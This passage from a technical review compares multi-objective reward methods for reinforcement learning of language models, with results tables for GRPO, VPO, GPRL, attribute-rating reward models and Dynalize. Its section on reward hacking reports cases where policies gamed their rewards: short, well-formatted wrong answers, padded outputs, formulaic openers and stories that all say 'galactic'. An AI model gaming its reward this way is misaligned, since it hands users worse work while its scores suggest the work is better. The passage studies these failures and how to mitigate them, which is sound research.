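| One answer, fixed weights (GRPO) | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
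| One answer, random weights | 0.712 | 0.728 | 0.414 | 0.432 |
| Several answers, fixed weights | 0.599 | 0.633 | 0.420 | 0.436 |
| Trained for the best of several attempts, fixed weights | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.526 | 0.577 |
| VPO | 0.742 | 0.832 | 0.512 | 0.593 |

Random weights made almost no difference when the policy wrote one answer at a time. Rewarding the best of several attempts produced most of the improvement over GRPO, and VPO added a little more when there were 30 attempts. But on the maze task, the original model scored 0.714 with 30 attempts, higher than any trained policy. VPO preserved more useful variety than GRPO but still lost some of what the original model had.

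VPO is designed for systems that can choose among many answers. GRPO did better than VPO on a set of programming problems when each model had only one attempt. VPO also did no better than fixed weights on UltraFeedback prompts, where a reward model's five scores rose and fell almost together. The Apertus correlations suggest that scores derived from preference labels may often do the same. Even when VPO produces a good set of answers, someone must decide which qualities matter most to choose one.

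### Prediction, training and values

A set of weights can predict labels well without describing what people value, as in the halo example. The right test for these weights is whether they predict new labels.

Weights can also be useful for training even if they don't predict anyone's choices. SAW might give formatting most of the weight while the policy is learning it, then shift that weight elsewhere. This wouldn't mean that people briefly cared more about formatting, so the weights should be judged by whether they produce a better final policy.

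Choosing weights is a value judgment about what to give up. A company paying for every token might accept GRPO's loss of accuracy on AIME in return for shorter answers, while a student checking homework might not. Preference labels can show which people would accept that trade-off, if they include choices between long correct answers and short wrong ones, but they can't show whose preferences should count when people disagree. Developers could let the training weights vary and judge the finished policy by the trade-offs it makes, which are easier to evaluate than a weight of 0.25.

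## Does a split reward resist reward hacking?

Reward hacking often improves answers on one quality but not on others. For example, if a reward model has learned from its labels that longer answers tend to win, the policy writes longer and longer answers, and its reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped getting better. Supporters of split rewards think separate dimensions would prevent this. If padding an answer raises its thoroughness score but lowers its clarity and brevity scores, the losses should offset the gain. Compositional Preference Models gave this idea some support, because they matched a gold reward more closely than a standard reward model did when used to choose among many outputs.

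The opposing argument is that each dimension score is also an imperfect measure, so a reward with five scores gives the policy five things to exploit. Exploiting the easiest one may be enough.

### When the easiest reward wins

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three available points. The problem came from adding the rewards together, since each one measured what it was supposed to.

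Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way, with equal weights, lowered its average accuracy on three benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%. Yuan and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to rewards that lag behind the others, fluctuate or stop improving, raised accuracy to 60.7%. But the average of its accuracy, format and length scores was 66.8, compared with 75.4 for equal weights. The model that was worse at mathematics therefore scored higher on the developer's own formula, which suggests that the weights were wrong. Equal weights don't always reduce accuracy, though, and they raised another model's from 8.5% to 15.9%.

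*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure with a five-part reward for an AI agent. The agent's scores for good behaviour kept rising after its accuracy began to fall at around step 1,302.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that this can happen even if the policy starts out favouring correct answers. In their model, a short guess always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability $\eta$. A careful attempt earns the brevity reward with probability $\eta$ and is correct with probability $\eta + (1-\eta)\rho$. If the two rewards are simply added, the guess leads by

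$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a careful attempt is correct 91% of the time and a guess only 10%, but the guess has the higher expected reward (1.10 versus 1.01). An idealised version of GRPO that starts with 45% careful attempts and 5% guesses still ends up always guessing. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, leads to the same result.

A smaller weight on brevity can help. If correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of $w$, the careful attempt wins when $\rho > w$, so the safe weight depends on how often the model succeeds when it tries. This may be why Li and colleagues found that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. They instead give the brevity reward only for correct answers, much like the conditioned length reward in GDPO's experiments. With this method, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of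 four attempts, compared with 22.0% when they added the rewards.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training image generators on several rewards delayed hacking and made it milder. Shortcuts could still take over if training went on long enough.

### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

The developers of these systems chose the rewards themselves. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues instead learn the dimensions from binary preference labels and keep them separate until they compute the policy update. Their method, GPRL, uses the General Preference Model (GPM), which compares outputs in several two-coordinate subspaces. They train a GPM with three subspaces on a public set of preference labels called Skywork-Reward, then freeze it. Each training step works as follows:

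1. The policy writes eight outputs for a prompt.
2. In each subspace, the GPM compares every output with the other seven. An output's average result is its score in that subspace.
3. GPRL normalises the scores in each subspace separately.
4. It takes a weighted sum of the normalised scores, which replaces the usual advantage in GRPO.

The last two steps closely follow GDPO but use subspaces instead of named rewards. The weights could depend on the prompt, but the main experiments set them all to 1. The paper suggests that the subspaces roughly correspond to helpfulness versus verbosity, factual accuracy versus fluency, and safety versus directness. Its experiments don't test these interpretations.

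GPRL also watches for signs that one subspace is taking over. At training step $t$, it calculates each subspace's share $\alpha_l^{(t)}$ of the total variance in the scores before normalisation. It then measures how far these shares have drifted from their starting values:

$$D(t) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(t)} \log \frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}.$$

If the shares start at one-third each and become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the drift is about 0.30. When the drift exceeds a threshold of 0.2, a controller multiplies each subspace's weight by $(\alpha_l^{(0)}/\alpha_l^{(t)})^{0.5}$ and rescales the weights so that their average is 1. Here, the new weights are 0.54, 1.02 and 1.44. The controller also multiplies the penalty for moving away from the reference policy by 1.5, up to a limit. Both changes gradually fade once the drift falls below the threshold.

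### GPRL's results

Umer and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared GPRL with GRPO using an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. They trained both reward models on the same labels. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, after three epochs (passes through the training prompts).

| Training | Size of reward model | Win rate, corrected for length | Uncorrected win rate | Average length |
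|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one score | 2B | 39.87% | 38.21% | 1,925 |
| GPRL | 2B | 51.08% | 45.21% | 1,699 |
| GRPO, one score | 8B | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1,893 |
| GPRL | 8B | 56.51% | 48.33% | 1,600 |

The paper gives the lengths in tokens. They are more likely to be characters, AlpacaEval's usual unit, because training limited outputs to 512 tokens.

Using the larger reward models, GPRL led by 14.6 points with the length correction and 7.8 without it. It also did better on three other benchmarks, including MT-Bench, where it scored 8.33 out of 10 compared with 7.69 for GRPO. However, the GRPO policy had peaked before the third epoch, so the table doesn't compare the best version of each policy.

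The next table shows what happened when the researchers changed parts of GPRL, using the larger GPM:

| Version | Epoch | Win rate, corrected for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPRL | 3 | 56.51% | 1,600 |
| One subspace | 3 | 44.21% | 1,738 |
| Two subspaces | 3 | 51.86% | 1,671 |
| Six subspaces | 3 | 55.74% | 1,648 |
| All subspaces normalised together | 3 | 52.34% | 2,104 |
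| No controller | 3 | 52.84% | 1,742 |
| Full GPRL | 5 | 56.47% | – |
| No controller | 5 | 47.82% | – |

Without the controller, the win rate fell from 55.92% after two epochs to 47.82% after five, even though GPRL still normalised three subspaces separately. Separating the dimensions was therefore not enough to prevent the decline. With the controller, the win rate stayed close to its peak, and by the fifth epoch it was 8.65 points higher than without the controller.

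### Whether the separate dimensions explain the gain

The paper's theoretical argument, Proposition 2, compares a balanced policy with a second policy that does better in one subspace and worse in all the others. Let $H$ be the second policy's weighted gain in that one subspace and $D$ its total weighted loss in the rest. The proposition assumes that $D > H$ and concludes that the second policy has the lower total advantage. But the second policy's total advantage differs from the balanced policy's by exactly $H - D$, so the conclusion only restates the assumption.

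Suppose all the weights are 1, and the lopsided policy gains 2 in one subspace and loses 0.8 in each of the other two. It comes out 0.4 ahead, even though the dimensions are separate. If it loses 1.2 in each instead, it ends up 0.4 behind. A single reward equal to the same weighted sum would rank the policies the same way in both cases. Umer and colleagues contrast GPRL with a scalar reward that prefers the lopsided policy, but that scalar has learned a different ranking.

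Normalisation limits the advantage an output can get from any one subspace to about 2.5 in a group of eight, however large its original score was. Ordinary GRPO puts a similar limit on the total advantage, but one quality can account for all of it.

One test used shared normalisation, dividing every subspace's scores by the same number. This ranks outputs by the plain sum of those scores, as a single reward would, except when the controller changes the weights. This version still beat GRPO with the Bradley–Terry reward by 10.4 points, so most of GPRL's 14.6-point lead doesn't depend on separate normalisation. The GPM may predict preferences more accurately, or the controller may have helped. Separate normalisation added the remaining 4.2 points, mainly by making answers shorter. Before the length correction, it raised the win rate only from 47.86% to 48.33%. This is evidence that separate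 normalisation limits the exploitation of length, but not that it improves answers much in other ways.

The gain from one subspace to three is also hard to interpret, because a GPM with one subspace may just predict preferences less accurately, and the ablation doesn't include each version's accuracy.

The controller's early benefit doesn't quite fit the explanation given for it. At the end of epoch 3, drift without the controller had reached only 0.11, below the threshold of 0.2, but the version with the controller was already 3.7 points better. Drift may have briefly crossed the threshold earlier. Some of the difference could also be variation between runs, because the version with the controller had been 2.0 points worse at epoch 2. The results at epoch 5 are more convincing, since drift without the controller had passed the threshold by then, reaching 0.27.

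Variance may also be a poor sign of hacking. If every output uses the same trick, the outputs no longer differ on it, so the share of variance in the subspace that rewards it may fall, and the controller would then give that subspace more weight. The controller could also amplify noise. In the earlier example, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, normalisation makes a point in the third subspace count 2.6 times as much as a point in the first, and the controller increases this to 7 times. Tightening the limit on policy change may only delay hacking. In the image experiments, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found similar hacking with and without a penalty on policy change once the rewards reached similar levels.

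GPRL's advantage over GRPO has been shown with one base model, one set of preference labels and an AI judge. Umer and colleagues also used GPRL on three other base models, which improved by 11 to 34 points, but they didn't train those models with a scalar reward for comparison.

### Using attribute ratings to train one score

Separate dimensions can also help train a reward model that later gives a single score. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts two heads on one language model. The first learns an overall reward from preference labels, and the second predicts ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss for the first head plus the squared error of the second head's predicted ratings. Both heads use the same internal features, so the ratings can also improve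 the overall reward. Preference labels don't contain these ratings, so they have to come from additional data. Depending on the experiment, this was either HelpSteer2, with 20,000 answers rated by people, or UltraFeedback, with 240,000 answers rated by GPT.

They give two theoretical reasons to expect a benefit. The first assumes that attribute ratings tend to rise with overall preference. If $\bar{r}(x,y)$ is the average predicted attribute score and $r(x,y)$ is the overall reward, there are constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ such that

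$$\bar{r}(x,y) \ge c\,r(x,y) - \varepsilon.$$

This guarantee is weak. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, an overall reward of 6 guarantees an average of at least 2, and a reward of 4 guarantees at least 1. The output with the lower reward could still have the higher average. The average can also be high when the score on one attribute is very low. Most importantly, the inequality applies to the model's predicted scores, and a policy that hacks the reward exploits errors in those predictions.

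The second argument is that attribute ratings provide more information about the shared features, so both heads should make smaller errors when there is enough data. That is plausible, but extra preference labels would provide more information too. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that searches for the remaining errors.

The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2B on one dataset, used them on prompts from another, and judged the results with a larger "gold" reward model. In one test, they trained a policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty for moving away from the original policy. In the other, they chose the best of up to 405 outputs. The gold score kept rising with the joint model in both tests, even when they used only its overall reward. ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality, improved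 slightly in the selection test, but its gold score fell during PPO, so separating out one known bias was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

For these tests, Zhang and colleagues used only HelpSteer2 answers that were also in the preference data, so the improvement came from the ratings and not from extra text. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked less well, and in the selection test it did worse than an ordinary reward model. When they built the reward models from a larger base model, Mistral-7B, even the ordinary one showed no clear hacking on the new prompts.

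GPT-4o also compared policies after PPO training. With 40,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2, it chose the policy trained with the joint model in 75.7% of cases and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 23.8%. With 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback, the figures were 71.3% and 28.0%.

A further test, meant to show what the ordinary reward had missed, scored two policies on five attributes. Training on the ordinary reward raised complexity and verbosity but lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while training on the joint model's overall reward raised all five. The scores came from the joint model's own attribute head, which shares its features with the reward that trained the second policy, so that policy's improvement is weak evidence.

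These results support collecting attribute ratings, but they don't show that the reward has to stay split. The joint model's overall reward resisted hacking about as well as an average of its two heads.

### Adding penalties to a single score

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, also keep a single overall reward, but they correct it during training. Every five steps, their method, Dynalize, gives a language model 32 of the policy's recent outputs and their rewards. The language model looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller judge model then checks every output against the list:

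$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j} h_j(x,y).$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, and $h_j$ is 1 if the output has fault $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two counselling replies have rewards of 2.1 and 1.8, but the first asks several questions at once. A penalty for this fault lowers its reward to 1.6, so the second reply now has the higher reward. Dynalize removes a penalty once none of the sampled outputs trigger it.

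Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on mental health counselling and, separately, on creative writing. The table shows scores on two outside benchmarks. "End" is an average over steps 150 to 200.

| Task | Training reward | Best score | Score at end | Reward model's score at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval, 1 to 6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
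| | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing (EQ-Bench, 0 to 100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone led to clear reward hacking, as rewards were higher but benchmark scores were worse. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize ended with lower rewards but better counselling and stories.

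The language model GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other judges rescored the counselling conversations and found gains of 0.46 and 0.64 at the end, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2. The largest gain was on a criterion that covers repetitive and formulaic language, which the penalties target. The other four criteria improved by 0.19 to 0.35, so the benefit wasn't only stylistic.

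Fixing the reward model in advance was less effective. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 labelled pairs that showed the faults Dynalize had found, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test labels barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a new policy still hacked it, mostly in different ways.

Dynalize resembles a split reward because each penalty is a named yes-or-no dimension with a weight of −0.5, and the total is still a weighted sum. But Dynalize can add a dimension when the policy starts exploiting the reward in a new way, whereas GPRL's three subspaces are fixed before training. The two methods haven't been compared on the same task, so their scores don't show which resists hacking better. Dynalize also needs a judge to check every output, and it can penalise a habit only after the policy has started to show it.
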